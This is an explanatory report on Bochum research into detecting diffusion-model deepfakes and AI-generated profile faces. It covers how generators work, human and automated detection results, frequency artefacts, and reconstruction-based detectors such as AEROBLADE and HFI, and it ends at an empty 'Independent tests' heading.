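# Bochum research on detecting diffusion-model deepfakes and AI-generated faces online

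## How image generators work and how a detector is judged

Researchers at Ruhr University Bochum in Germany and several partner institutes study how to tell AI-generated images from photographs. Their two main questions are whether a program can recognise images from diffusion models, the type of generator behind Stable Diffusion and many other text-to-image tools, and how common generated faces are on a real social media platform. *Towards the Detection of Diffusion Model Deepfakes* (Ricker, Damm and colleagues, 2022) addresses the first question with laboratory tests of detectors on images of known origin. (A deepfake is a picture, video or recording that a neural network has made or altered and that passes for authentic.) *AI-Generated Faces in the Real World* (Ricker, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2024) addresses the second using nearly 15 million profile pictures from Twitter, now called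 X, collected in March 2023. The count covers only one older kind of generated face, the kind on thispersondoesnotexist.com, and gives no figure for diffusion images.

Jonas Ricker, a doctoral student at Bochum, and his colleague Asja Fischer co-wrote both papers with Thorsten Holz of the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Saarbrücken. For the Twitter study, they also worked with Dennis Assenmacher of GESIS, a social science institute in Cologne, and Erwin Quiring, who works at Bochum and at the research institute ICSI in Berkeley. The German Research Foundation provided much of the money through CASA, a Cluster of Excellence for IT security at Bochum. In Ruhr University Bochum's *How artificially generated images give themselves away*, from June 2023, Ricker said the cluster is concerned with large-scale attackers, such as governments or intelligence services, that have the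 means to spread propaganda with deepfakes.

### Three kinds of generator

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the generative adversarial network, or GAN. It consists of two neural networks that train against each other. The generator G takes a list of random numbers z and turns it into an image, G(z). The discriminator D receives an image x, sometimes real and sometimes generated, and outputs the probability that it is real. Training alternates between them: one update pushes the discriminator towards the right labels, the next pushes the generator towards images that the discriminator takes for real. As a formula, the two networks pull the same quantity in opposite directions:

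min over G, max over D: E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Here E stands for the average over many images. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. After training, the generator produces an image in a single pass, without the discriminator.

Goodfellow and colleagues proved that with networks of unlimited capacity, training ends when generated images follow exactly the same distribution as real ones, and the best possible discriminator outputs ½ for every image. No detector could then do better than chance. Real generators have limited capacity and don't reach that point, so detection depends on how much the distribution of their images still differs from that of real ones.

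StyleGAN2, which generates portraits, is the most important GAN for the Twitter study. It produces the faces on thispersondoesnotexist.com, where anyone can get a new face on each visit, for free and without technical knowledge.

A diffusion model gets to an image by another route. During training, the procedure takes a real image and buries it in random noise, a little at a time. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, used 1,000 steps. There is no need to run them one by one, because a single formula gives the noisy image at any step t:

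xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

In this formula, x₀ is the original image, xₜ is the image after t steps, and ε is Gaussian noise, a random value for every pixel. The number ᾱₜ ("alpha bar") lies between 0 and 1 and sets the proportions of image and noise. It is the product of (1 − β) over all steps up to t, where β is the small amount of noise variance added at each step. If ᾱₜ is 0.64, for example, the image is scaled by 0.8 and the noise by 0.6. Ho and colleagues increase β from 0.0001 to 0.02, which leaves the original at under 1% of its strength by the last step.

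The network takes xₜ and the step number t as input and learns to predict the noise ε. Training minimises the squared difference between the true and predicted noise. To make a picture, the program starts from pure noise. At each step, it uses the network to predict the noise in the image, removes a small part of that noise and adds a little fresh noise, until it reaches step zero. The resulting image was never in the training data. Generating it takes many passes through the network, whereas a GAN needs only one.

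Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, set out to reduce that computation. Training the strongest diffusion models on pixels took 150 to 1,000 days on a single graphics processor of the time, and they argued that much of this computation went into details nobody can see. Their latent diffusion model therefore works on a compressed version of the image. They first train an autoencoder, which consists of an encoder network that shrinks an image and a decoder network that rebuilds it. With a shrinking factor of 8, a 512 by 512 pixel image becomes a grid of 64 by 64 cells. Then they train a diffusion model on these grids, with the same noising and noise prediction as before. To generate an image, the model denoises a random grid step by step, and the decoder expands the finished grid to full size in one pass.

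Stable Diffusion builds on this design. The decoder makes the final pixels, and Rombach and colleagues trained the autoencoder partly against a discriminator, as in a GAN. As a result, a latent diffusion model can leave traces that a diffusion model working directly on pixels does not, which matters for detection. There are other types of generator too, such as autoregressive generators, which build an image piece by piece. Ruhr University Bochum lists a 2026 paper on them among Ricker's publications.

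### How well people do

One argument for automatic detection is that people are bad at recognizing generated media themselves. For *A Representative Study on Human Detection of Artificially Generated Media Across Countries*, Frank, Herbert and colleagues (2023), including Ricker, Fischer and Holz, surveyed 3,002 people in the USA, Germany and China between June and September 2022, about a thousand in each country. They preregistered the design and analysis plan, and randomly assigned each participant to judge either audio, images or text. People in the image group saw 32 faces, 16 photographs and 16 made by StyleGAN2, and rated each from −3 (definitely non-human) to +3 (definitely human). They knew that the set contained both kinds but not in what proportion.

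After removing people who gave every item the same rating or took an unusually short or long time, Frank and colleagues had 2,609 participants. Average accuracy on images was 48.58% in the USA, 45.90% in Germany and 49.93% in China, compared with 50% for chance. They concluded that most participants were guessing. Participants tended to rate faces as human whether they were real or fake. In the USA, they did so for 77.70% of the fake faces and 74.23% of the real ones, and in Germany for 78.64% and 70.86%. In China, both rates were about 61%.

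The faces were hard to judge because they came from an earlier collection whose makers had picked fakes without obvious flaws and matched each to a similar real portrait. But participants knew they were looking for fakes, unlike people scrolling through a social network, so Frank and colleagues suspected that people would do worse in everyday use. They also warned that their conclusions would become outdated as generators changed.

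Later results vary widely with the pictures used. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, gave 165 users a deliberately difficult set with fakes from the generator Midjourney, and their average accuracy was 54%. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, found an average of 85.2% among 1,664 people who judged real portraits and portraits from ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3. That figure slightly overstates their skill, since two thirds of the picture pool was artificial and a participant who always answered "AI" could expect about 67%, but it is still too high for every answer to have been a guess. Kamali, Chatzimparmpas and Nakamura (2025), in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, drew on more than 50,000 participants and found that accuracy depended on how complex the scene was, how long the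 image stayed on screen and whether a person had hand-picked the fakes.

Automated detectors have two advantages even over people who are good at spotting fakes. They can check far more images. Nobody can look through 15 million pictures, and even someone who is right 85% of the time misjudges about one in seven. Detectors can also use traces that people cannot see. In the video study *DF26* (2026), viewers called clips from one generator fake 25.2% of the time, about as often as they called genuine clips fake (24.0%), yet detectors still found usable traces.

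### Scores, thresholds and errors

A detector gives each image a score for how likely it is to be generated, and every image that scores above a threshold counts as fake. Lowering the threshold catches more fakes but also wrongly flags more real photographs. A detector's quality is therefore hard to measure with one number, and the Bochum papers use four.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real image. It doesn't require a threshold. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

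The other three measures depend on where the threshold is set. Suppose a collection holds 10,000 real photographs and 1,000 fakes, and the threshold is set so that the detector wrongly flags 1% of the photographs, which makes 100 false alarms. If it catches 400 of the fakes at that setting, its detection rate at 1% false alarms, written Pd@1%FAR in the papers, is 40%. The false negative rate, the share of fakes it misses, is 60%. The false discovery rate, the share of flagged images that are real, is 100 out of 500, or 20%.

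If the same detector, at the same threshold, is run on the 10,000 photographs with only 10 fakes among them, it catches 4 fakes and still flags 100 photographs. The detection rate is still 40%, but 100 of the 104 flagged images are real, so the false discovery rate rises to 96%. The rarer fakes are, the more likely it is that a flagged image is real. A detector with a 1% false alarm rate would wrongly flag about 150,000 of the pictures in the Twitter study, so the count there needed a much stricter detector.

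The detector in the example could easily have an AUROC of 90%. AUROC covers every possible threshold, including ones no platform could use because they would flag half of all photographs. Ricker and colleagues therefore called it overly optimistic in the diffusion study and also reported the detection rate at 1% false alarms, with large-scale filtering of social media in mind. Where the two measures lead to different conclusions, the detection rate is the better guide to practical use.

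### The starting point in Bochum

Before diffusion models became dominant, research at Bochum focused on GANs. *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition* (Frank, Eisenhofer and colleagues, 2020) examined the frequency spectrum, which describes an image as a sum of waves. Low frequencies carry coarse structure and gradual colour changes, and high frequencies carry edges and fine detail. In photographs, the strength of the waves falls smoothly as frequency rises. Frank and colleagues averaged the spectra of 10,000 StyleGAN faces and found that the high frequencies were too strong and that a regular grid of bright points covered the whole spectrum. Images of dogs from four GANs often had the grid as well. Other researchers had described such a pattern in 2019, but the Bochum team investigated it further.

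The researchers suspected that upsampling caused the grid. A GAN starts from a short list of numbers and enlarges it layer by layer into a full image, and each enlargement fills in missing values from their neighbours. To test this, they trained StyleGAN three times on pictures of bedrooms, each time with a different method of filling in the values, and found that smoother methods produced a fainter grid.

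The grid made detection very easy. Frank and colleagues took 16,000 photographs of faces and 16,000 StyleGAN faces and trained a linear classifier, which only weights each input value and adds up the results. It classified 75.78% of the test images correctly from raw pixels and 100% from the frequency spectrum. Smoother upsampling made detection harder but did not prevent it. In the bedroom experiment, the linear classifier's accuracy fell from 98.24% with the crudest upsampling method to 84.20% with the smoothest, while a small non-linear network still classified every image correctly.

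Image processing was a bigger problem for detection. Another Bochum network classified bedroom pictures as real or as the output of one of four GANs, with 99.64% accuracy on clean images. When the researchers compressed about half of the test images, as websites routinely do on upload, accuracy fell to 71.86%. Adding compressed images to the training data raised it to 94.83%. Soon afterwards, Nicholas Carlini and Hany Farid showed that an attacker could evade the classifier with specially crafted changes to an image.

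Frank and colleagues expected their method to remain usable because it relied on a basic property of GANs at the time, which was that they expanded a few numbers into a large image. Within two years, diffusion models had caught up with GANs in image quality. A diffusion model that works on pixels starts from noise as large as the finished image, but its network still contains upsampling layers, so nobody could tell in advance whether its images would contain the grid.

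## Tests of old and retrained detectors on diffusion images

By 2022, several detectors could recognise images from GANs they had not been trained on. Ricker and colleagues tested whether these detectors also worked on diffusion images, and whether retraining helped. They posted the results in October 2022 and published them in 2024 at VISAPP, a computer vision conference.

The main test covered five GANs and five diffusion models, all trained on the same collection of bedroom photographs, LSUN Bedroom, at 256 by 256 pixels. The shared training data matter because a detector can react to a picture's subject, cropping or compression, so different data could have caused a gap in scores between GANs and diffusion models. Two of the diffusion models also had versions trained on churches. At a false alarm rate of 1%, one detector caught 22.2% and 48.9% of the two models' bedroom images but 85.8%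 and 90.2% of their church images. Ricker and colleagues attributed the difference to a bias in the church data.

The diffusion models included DDPM, the original one by Ho and colleagues; ADM, a stronger pixel-based successor; and the latent diffusion model by Rombach and colleagues.

### Ready-made detectors

The three detectors are neural networks, each named after its lead author and publication year. Wang2020 was trained on 720,000 images, half photographs and half made by ProGAN, an early GAN. Its makers blurred and compressed some of the training images, which helped it detect images from unfamiliar generators. Gragnaniello2021 uses almost the same network but does not shrink the image in the first layer. Mandelli2022 combines five networks trained on different data and scores about 200 patches of each image. Wang2020 and Gragnaniello2021 each come in two variants, which makes five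 detectors in all.

Ricker and colleagues ran the detectors on 10,000 real and 10,000 generated bedroom images for each generator. The table gives averages in percent, including the detection rate at a 1% false alarm rate.

| Detector | AUROC, GANs | Detection rate, GANs | AUROC, diffusion | Detection rate, diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang2020, more blur and compression in training | 97.4 | 74.3 | 78.6 | 9.0 |
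| Wang2020, less blur and compression in training | 95.7 | 69.1 | 76.6 | 6.8 |
| Gragnaniello2021, trained on ProGAN | 100.0 | 99.7 | 91.4 | 25.7 |
| Gragnaniello2021, trained on StyleGAN2 | 99.9 | 98.9 | 89.4 | 25.1 |
| Mandelli2022 | 80.4 | 29.5 | 61.4 | 2.0 |

The detectors' AUROC was on average 15.2 points lower on diffusion images than on GAN images. The best detector, Gragnaniello2021 trained on ProGAN, still reached 91.4% on diffusion images. But at a false alarm rate of 1%, it caught only 25.7% of the fakes on average, which Ricker and colleagues called unacceptable for realistic use. The share it caught ranged from 5.2% for ADM to 42.1% for latent diffusion.

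Better image quality doesn't explain why the detectors did worse on diffusion images than on GAN images. Two of the GANs beat all five diffusion models on the Fréchet inception distance, a standard measure of how closely generated images resemble real ones as a group, yet the best detector still caught more than 99% of the images from those two GANs.

It did worse still on popular text-to-image tools, catching 4.0% of images from Stable Diffusion 1.1, 2.8% from version 1.5, 1.1% from version 2.1 and 3.3% from Midjourney v5. Random scores would catch 1%. The StyleGAN2-trained variant caught 13.6% and 18.3% on the two older Stable Diffusion versions, but no more than 3.3% on Midjourney. Mandelli2022 had an AUROC of 18.3% on Midjourney, far below chance, so it usually rated the photographs as more likely to be fake than the generated images. This comparison is less rigorous than the bedroom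 test because the photographs came from a separate web collection and there were only 300 Midjourney images.

The Twitter study looked only for StyleGAN2 faces, and detectors of this period handled that family of generators well. Researchers could not have used any of these ready-made detectors for a similar count of diffusion images.

### Retraining and its asymmetry

To test whether diffusion images carry any usable traces, Ricker and colleagues trained a new detector with the Wang2020 design for each of the ten generators. For each detector, they used 78,000 training images, half real and half fake, and another 2,000 to monitor the training. They also trained one detector on all five GANs, one on all five diffusion models and one on all ten generators.

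Every detector became almost perfect on images from the generator it had trained on, so diffusion images carry traces that a network can learn. These traces also carried over between diffusion models. A detector trained only on ADM caught more than 90% of the fakes from each of the other four models at a 1% false alarm rate.

Detection transferred better from diffusion models to GANs than the other way around. The detector trained on all the diffusion models caught 94.26% of GAN images, although its training data included none, while the detector trained on all the GANs caught 26.34% of diffusion images.

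To explain this, the researchers took the 2,048 features that the network computes for each image just before classifying it and plotted them in two dimensions, so that images with similar features appear close together. GAN and diffusion images lay close together for the detector trained on diffusion models, but formed separate groups for the detectors trained on GANs or on both families. Ricker and colleagues concluded that GAN images contain conspicuous traces specific to GANs, such as the grid in the frequency spectrum, and that a network trained on GANs mostly learns those. Diffusion images have fewer such traces, so a network trained on them has to learn subtler ones, which GAN images also contain. The plots fit this explanation but don't identify the shared traces.

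Ojha, Li and Lee (2023) were more pessimistic about such training in *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models*. They found that Wang2020 classified over 99% of photographs correctly but detected only 3.05% of the images from a latent diffusion model. In their account, the network learns the fingerprint of the fakes in its training data, and "real" becomes a "sink class" for everything else. Ricker and colleagues replied that detectors fail to transfer between families of generators in only one direction.

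The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the network that Ojha and colleagues analysed was trained on ProGAN and so tests only transfer from GANs to diffusion models, where both teams found failure. Their explanation is also consistent with a detector working on new fakes that carry a similar fingerprint. The teams differ on the remedy. Ojha and colleagues proposed taking image features from CLIP, a large network trained to match pictures with captions, instead of training the features on fakes. Comparing each image with its nearest neighbours in CLIP's features raised accuracy on unseen diffusion and autoregressive images by 25.9 points over Wang2020.

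Other studies disagree on whether detectors transfer better from diffusion images to GAN images than the reverse. *DIRE for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (2023) reported 99% accuracy on GAN images for a detector trained only on diffusion images, and *AdaptPrompt* (2025) also found that diffusion-trained detectors handle GANs well but not the reverse. In *On the detection of synthetic images generated by diffusion models* (2022), Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues trained the Gragnaniello2021 design on latent diffusion alone and tested it on resized and compressed images. Its AUROC ranged from 78.3% to 91.8% on five GANs, while the same design trained on ProGAN scored between 64.4% and 93.7% on five diffusion models, so neither direction had a clear advantage. A survey, *Fully AI-Generated Image Detection* (2025), states that retraining on diffusion images does not restore generalization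 to GANs. *Reduce the Artifacts Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) found that DDA, a detector trained on diffusion reconstructions, scored 17.5 points lower on GAN images than on diffusion images.

The asymmetry is therefore well supported for the Bochum bedroom images, but it is not a general rule. One likely reason is that four of the five Bochum diffusion models work directly on pixels, whereas Corvi and colleagues trained their detector on images from a latent diffusion model, whose decoder leaves strong traces of its own.

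### Compression, blur and noise

Corvi and colleagues pointed out that tests on unaltered files can be too easy, because cameras compress photographs and generators often save images uncompressed, so a detector can tell them apart by compression alone.

Ricker and colleagues altered every test image in one of four ways: blurring it, cropping it by 5 to 20% and enlarging it again, compressing it as a JPEG at a quality between 10 and 75, or adding random noise. They ran the best ready-made detector on the results, then a fine-tuned one, which was the released Wang2020 detector trained further on images from all five diffusion models. The table shows detection rates at a 1% false alarm rate, averaged from their figures for each generator.

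| Images | Ready-made, GANs | Ready-made, diffusion | Fine-tuned, diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 99.7% | 25.7% | 99.9% |
| Blurred | 93.2% | 9.6% | 99.7% |
| Cropped | 99.0% | 26.8% | 99.9% |
| Compressed | 82.7% | 5.0% | 73.0% |
| With noise | 56.7% | 7.6% | 12.1% |

The ready-made detector's AUROC on diffusion images fell by 12.7 points with blur, 15.0 with compression and about 12.5 with noise. Compression lowered its AUROC on GAN images by only 1 point, but its detection rate fell from almost no missed fakes to about one missed in six.

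After fine-tuning, blur no longer hurt the detector's performance and compression hurt it much less. But the detector still did poorly on noisy images, where its AUROC was about 71% and it missed nearly nine in ten fakes. Ricker and colleagues offered two possible explanations. Diffusion models generate images by removing noise, so added noise might hide the traces this process leaves. Alternatively, the detector may have done poorly because its training images included blurred and compressed ones but no noisy ones. Training with noisy images would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

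The retraining and image-alteration experiments used only bedroom images, which were far smaller than a modern phone picture. The retrained detectors were never tested on images from Stable Diffusion or Midjourney, and all ten bedroom generators are now old. The near-perfect scores show that a detector can learn to recognize a known generator's images when the subject matter is familiar, which is much easier than judging an arbitrary picture from the internet.

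### Newer generators and images shared online

In *AIGI-26*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the basic experiment with 26 generators from 2025 and 2026 and included Wang2020 among the detectors. As released, Wang2020 caught 9.4% of the fakes. After retraining on a small share of the new images, it caught 86.6% but also flagged 16.9% of the photographs as fake. Much of the gain disappeared on two other collections of recent images, where the retrained version classified only 66.1% and 68.0% correctly and flagged about half of the photographs. Ding and colleagues' own detector did little better on these collections, with 69.8% and 68.3% classified correctly.

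Most people who use a detector do not retrain it. Ren, Zhou and colleagues tested 23 released detectors on 2.6 million images in *How well are open sourced AI-generated image detection models out-of-the-box* (2026). The best detector averaged 75.0% accuracy, and the detectors averaged only 18 to 30% on images from Flux Dev, Firefly v4 and Midjourney v7. Some of the researchers work for a company that sells detection tools, but the results of Ding and colleagues are consistent with theirs.

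A detector can also score lower on newer versions of the same product. In *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026), the released detector B-Free scored 98.5 on Midjourney v5, 88.5 on v6.1 and 77.0 on v7. Newer generators are not always harder to detect, though, as B-Free scored 92.9 on Google's Nano Banana Pro.

Developers now train detectors to handle altered images much more thoroughly than they did in 2022. Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026), in *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild*, describe a competition with 42 generators and 36 kinds of alteration, including noise. The organisers kept images from the commercial generators out of the training data. One team combined two very large networks and trained them on images that each had up to six distortions. Their system processes 2.21 images per second on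 one high-end graphics processor, so it would need about 11 weeks to process 15 million profile pictures.

The most encouraging results for images on social media come from Konstantinidou, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Challenges of AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild*. They collected 10,000 images from Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X, half of them AI-generated. A detector trained only on laboratory images reached an AUROC of 83.5%. Adding 600,000 AI images from Twitter and as many photographs to the training data raised the AUROC to 98.2%. However, the AI images in the test came from accounts that openly post AI images, and people who want to deceive may choose different kinds of images.

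Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested that harder case in *WildAIGC-Bench*, using 600 generated or edited images that had circulated online, many of them as evidence for false claims, and 638 genuine photographs of related subjects. Ten detectors that judge only the image caught 27.6% of the fakes on average and wrongly flagged 11.6% of the photographs. One of them had averaged 95.0% balanced accuracy (the mean of the share of fakes caught and the share of photographs accepted as genuine) on eight other test collections, and 91.3% on the one by Konstantinidou and colleagues, but reached 60.6% here. Part of the drop reflects a different task, since some of the fakes are photographs with only a small area changed.

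Commercial tools also had trouble with altered photographs. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested several on pictures related to the Iran war. Only Hive and Sightengine raised no false alarms, but they were the worst at recognising heavily altered photographs, and Sightengine caught 5 of 15.

General-purpose AI models did better than the specialised detectors in the test by Yu and colleagues. The best, Gemini-3.8-Flash, caught 60.0% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 1.6% of the photographs. These models partly rely on evidence such as captions, visible watermarks and knowledge of the event. When the researchers cropped away the surrounding post, the general-purpose models' detection rate on the affected images fell by 12.8 points on average, while the image-only detectors' rate rose by 5 points.

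## What gives generated images away: frequency errors and reconstruction

Retrained detectors are almost perfect on the generators they were trained on, but it is not possible to tell from their scores which traces they use. Ricker and colleagues therefore also examined the diffusion images directly, using the kind of frequency analysis that had exposed the grid in GAN images in 2020.

The researchers converted 10,000 images from each of the ten bedroom generators to greyscale, subtracted a smoothed copy of each to bring out fine detail, and averaged the spectra. All five GANs showed strong artefacts, mostly a regular grid. Four of the five diffusion models showed almost none, but the latent diffusion model produced a grid that was fainter than those of the GANs and still clearly visible.

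Researchers disagree about what causes the grid, and this result bears on the question. Pixel-based diffusion models also contain upsampling layers, so upsampling alone does not seem to be enough to cause the grid. Some researchers attribute it to the discriminator's failure to correct the spectrum during GAN training. The latent diffusion model fits that explanation because its final pixels come from an autoencoder trained partly against a discriminator. Ricker and colleagues suspected the autoencoder for this reason, but they did not test one trained without a discriminator.

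### Too little fine detail

Ricker and colleagues reduced each spectrum to a curve showing the average strength at each frequency, from coarse structure to fine detail. Four of the five GANs had too much strength at high frequencies, while the diffusion models tended to have too little, most noticeably DDPM, its successor IDDPM, and ADM. The latent diffusion model again resembled the GANs, with a rise at high frequencies.

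To find out when the detail goes missing, they followed ADM through the denoising process. At each step they compared the average spectrum of 512 unfinished images with that of 50,000 photographs, using the relative error

S_err = S_fake / S_real − 1

where S is the strength at a given frequency. An error of 0 is a perfect match, and −0.2 means that the generated images have 20% less strength at that frequency than photographs do.

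ADM's steps count down from 1,000, where the image is pure noise and the error is very large. The error starts to fall around step 300 and is smallest at about step 10, when the images still contain visible noise. In the last ten steps the model removes that noise and some of the fine detail with it, so the error turns negative, mainly at high frequencies. Stopping at step 10 did not make the images harder to detect with a simple classifier, probably because of the leftover noise.

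Ricker and colleagues traced the missing detail to the way diffusion models are trained. The training loss adds up the squared errors of the network's noise predictions over all steps:

L = Σ w(t) · E[‖ε − ε_θ(xₜ, t)‖²]

Here ε is the true noise, ε_θ is the network's prediction and w(t) is the weight of step t. A model settles the content of a picture early in denoising and fills in the fine detail near step 0, so the weights near step 0 affect how hard training works on detail. The original DDPM gives every step a weight of 1. The statistical theory behind diffusion models, which aims to make real images as probable as possible under the model, calls for different weights:

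w(t) = βₜ² / (2σₜ² αₜ (1 − ᾱₜ))

As before, βₜ and ᾱₜ describe the noise added in training. αₜ is 1 − βₜ, and σₜ² is the variance of the fresh noise added during generation. With DDPM's noise schedule and σₜ² set equal to βₜ, the weight is about 0.5 at step 1 and 0.0055 at step 500. The theory gives step 1, the last denoising step, about 90 times the weight of step 500, while DDPM weights them equally. Developers use the simpler loss because the theoretical one is harder to optimise and produces worse-looking pictures.

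Two observations support this explanation. IDDPM and ADM, which are trained on the simple loss plus 0.001 times the theoretical one, produce images whose spectra are closer to those of photographs than DDPM's are. Generating an image in more steps also reduces the shortfall. But IDDPM and ADM differ from DDPM in other ways too, and the last steps are difficult whatever their weight, because the noise left to predict is a tiny part of the image. Ricker and colleagues accepted that the network's ability to predict faint noise matters more than the weighting.

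Images from an ADM model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, are harder to reconcile with the theory. They had too much strength at high frequencies, whereas the bedroom images had too little. Ricker and colleagues pointed out that ADM's developers had used 250 steps for ImageNet and 1,000 for the bedrooms. This difference is a weak explanation, because using fewer steps for the bedrooms had made the shortfall larger. Ricker and colleagues concluded that such errors depend heavily on how a model was trained, so a detector could not simply look for missing detail.

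The spectrum is also much less useful for detecting diffusion images than for detecting GAN images. Ricker and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on small greyscale crops, once on the pixels and once on each of four versions of the spectrum. With the best version of the spectrum for each generator, accuracy averaged 90.9% on GANs and 63.1% on diffusion models, where guessing gives 50%. Among the diffusion models, the classifier did best on the latent diffusion model, at 73.0%, as expected from the grid. On ADM it reached only 54.7%. The retrained networks' near-perfect scores on the same generators must therefore depend on patterns more complicated than the strength of individual frequencies.

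### Using the generator's own autoencoder

The autoencoder that probably causes the grid can also be used to detect generated images. *AEROBLADE* (Ricker, Lukovnikov and Fischer, 2024) proposed passing an image through the autoencoder of a latent diffusion model and measuring how much the copy differs from the original. A small difference suggests that the image is generated. The method needs no training on real or fake images, only a threshold.

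Their explanation is that a decoder can produce only a limited range of images. A generated image came out of the decoder, so it already lies within that range and the autoencoder can rebuild it closely. A photograph usually lies outside, and the autoencoder replaces it with the nearest image it can make, which changes fine details. Since an investigator rarely knows which generator to suspect, AEROBLADE tries several autoencoders and keeps the smallest error:

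Δ(x) = min over i of d(x, Dᵢ(Eᵢ(x)))

Eᵢ and Dᵢ are the encoder and decoder of model i, and d measures the distance between two images. The choice of d matters a lot, and comparing pixel values works poorly. Ricker and colleagues used LPIPS, which feeds both images through an image-recognition network and compares the network's internal responses. An early layer that responds to small details gave the best results.

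The researchers tested AEROBLADE on 1,000 photographs and 1,000 images from each of seven generators: three versions of Stable Diffusion, three of Midjourney, and Kandinsky 2.1. For Stable Diffusion and Kandinsky, which are open models, they derived the prompts from the photographs so that real and generated pictures had similar content. They measured performance by average precision. To compute it, they ranked the images from most to least suspicious, calculated at each fake the share of images up to that point that were fake, and averaged these shares. With equal numbers of real and fake images, guessing scores about 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. AEROBLADE averaged 0.992 across the seven generators.

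The table shows how much depends on having the right autoencoder.

| Images from | Stable Diffusion 1 autoencoder | Stable Diffusion 2 autoencoder | Kandinsky autoencoder | Smallest error of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.991 | 0.722 | 0.552 | 0.978 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.777 | 0.996 | 0.623 | 0.994 |
| Kandinsky 2.1 | 0.878 | 0.879 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Midjourney 5.1 | 0.924 | 0.997 | 0.858 | 0.996 |

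For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the score is 0.991 with the matching autoencoder and 0.722 with the one from Stable Diffusion 2. Taking the smallest error across three autoencoders raises it to 0.978. This is slightly below the matching score because real photographs are also more likely to have a low error when three autoencoders are tried. Midjourney's autoencoder is not public, but the one from Stable Diffusion 2 worked almost perfectly on its images, which suggests that the two are similar. Ricker and colleagues argued that a large enough pool of public autoencoders would cover most latent diffusion models in practical use, and that companies could publish their autoencoders while keeping the rest of a model private.

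At a false alarm rate of 5%, AEROBLADE caught between 96.3% and 99.9% of the fakes from each generator. The detector by Corvi and colleagues caught at least 99.9%, but it was trained on 400,000 images. It was also more robust than AEROBLADE when the researchers compressed, blurred or cropped the images or added noise to them.

In the same comparison, the detector DIRE performed no better than chance, although its reported 99% accuracy on GAN images had seemed to support the asymmetry between diffusion and GAN training. Ricker and colleagues suspected that DIRE's developers had saved the training data for real images as compressed JPEGs and the data for generated images uncompressed, so the detector may have learned to recognise compression.

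AEROBLADE compares images region by region, so it can also give some indication of which part of a photograph someone has replaced. When Ricker and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to fill in rectangles in real photographs, the filled areas stood out on a map of reconstruction errors, especially where the picture was complex. They showed this only through examples.

### The problem of plain backgrounds

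An image of a clear sky or a blank wall is easy to reconstruct, whether it came from a camera or a generator. Ricker and colleagues found that simple patches of photographs had much lower reconstruction errors than complex ones. They were mainly concerned about missing simple generated images such as logos, which they considered less harmful than photorealistic pictures. But plain backgrounds can also make a detector flag real photographs as generated, which is the more serious error for a platform where most pictures are real.

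Choi, Park and colleagues (2024), in *HFI*, showed the effect with photographs of Halloween pumpkins, many of them against dark, uniform backgrounds. AEROBLADE struggled to separate them from images by Stable Diffusion 2. Their correction, HFI, compares the error of an image with the error of a slightly blurred copy:

HFI(x) = d(x, D(E(x))) − d(F(x), D(E(F(x))))

F is the blur. A plain background looks almost the same after blurring, so it adds about the same error to both terms and cancels out, leaving the effect of fine detail. In one test with the matching autoencoder, the ten generated images that AEROBLADE rated least suspicious had an average error of 0.029, while the ten most suspicious photographs averaged 0.003. HFI lowered the average for those generated images to −0.011, meaning the autoencoder rebuilt their blurred copies less accurately than the originals.

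On GenImage, a collection of images from eight generators, HFI raised the average precision from AEROBLADE's 0.935 to 0.977. The gain was smaller on SynthBuster, which covers nine text-to-image models, with a rise from 0.796 to 0.825. Both methods did badly on SynthBuster's images from DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3 and Adobe's Firefly, whose autoencoders were not available. They also did worse on portraits than on everyday scenes. On a set of faces from Stable Diffusion, AEROBLADE averaged 0.704 and HFI 0.742. On faces that version 2.1 generated from text alone, they scored 0.459 and 0.536, although the test included a version 2 autoencoder. Profile pictures usually show faces, so these results give little support for using either method to count diffusion images on Twitter.

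In *A Debiased Reconstruction-based Framework for Training-Free Detection of AI-Generated Images*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) isolated the background problem more directly by blacking out the backgrounds of 1,100 real pumpkin photographs. The errors fell to about the level of generated images. Their detector, RDD, builds on HFI by taking an image's HFI score and subtracting a fraction of the score for a copy rotated by 90 degrees. It uses rotation because this leaves a plain background plain but makes a generated image harder to rebuild.

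RDD has a second part for detecting images from generators other than latent diffusion models. It adds a little noise to the compressed version of an image and checks how well the diffusion model predicts that noise. The prediction should be better for real images than for images from unrelated generators, because the model was trained on real images. RDD again compares the result with the result for a rotated version of the image, then squares the resulting score and multiplies it by the score from the first part.

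Choi and colleagues tested AEROBLADE and RDD on the same ten generators of bedroom images that the Bochum team had used in 2022. AEROBLADE had an AUROC of 47.6%, slightly worse than guessing, and RDD had 94.0%. On GenImage, AEROBLADE reached 93.2% and RDD 98.1%. It is unsurprising that AEROBLADE failed on bedroom images from the GANs and pixel-based models, which have no such autoencoder. But it also reached only 60.1% on the latent diffusion model, which shows again how much the method depends on the right autoencoder.

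In *AEDR*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) correct for image complexity in a different way. They rebuild an image twice in a row and use the ratio of the two reconstruction errors to identify the model that made it. They reported 25.5% higher accuracy at this task than earlier reconstruction methods on eight latent diffusion models.

### Independent tests

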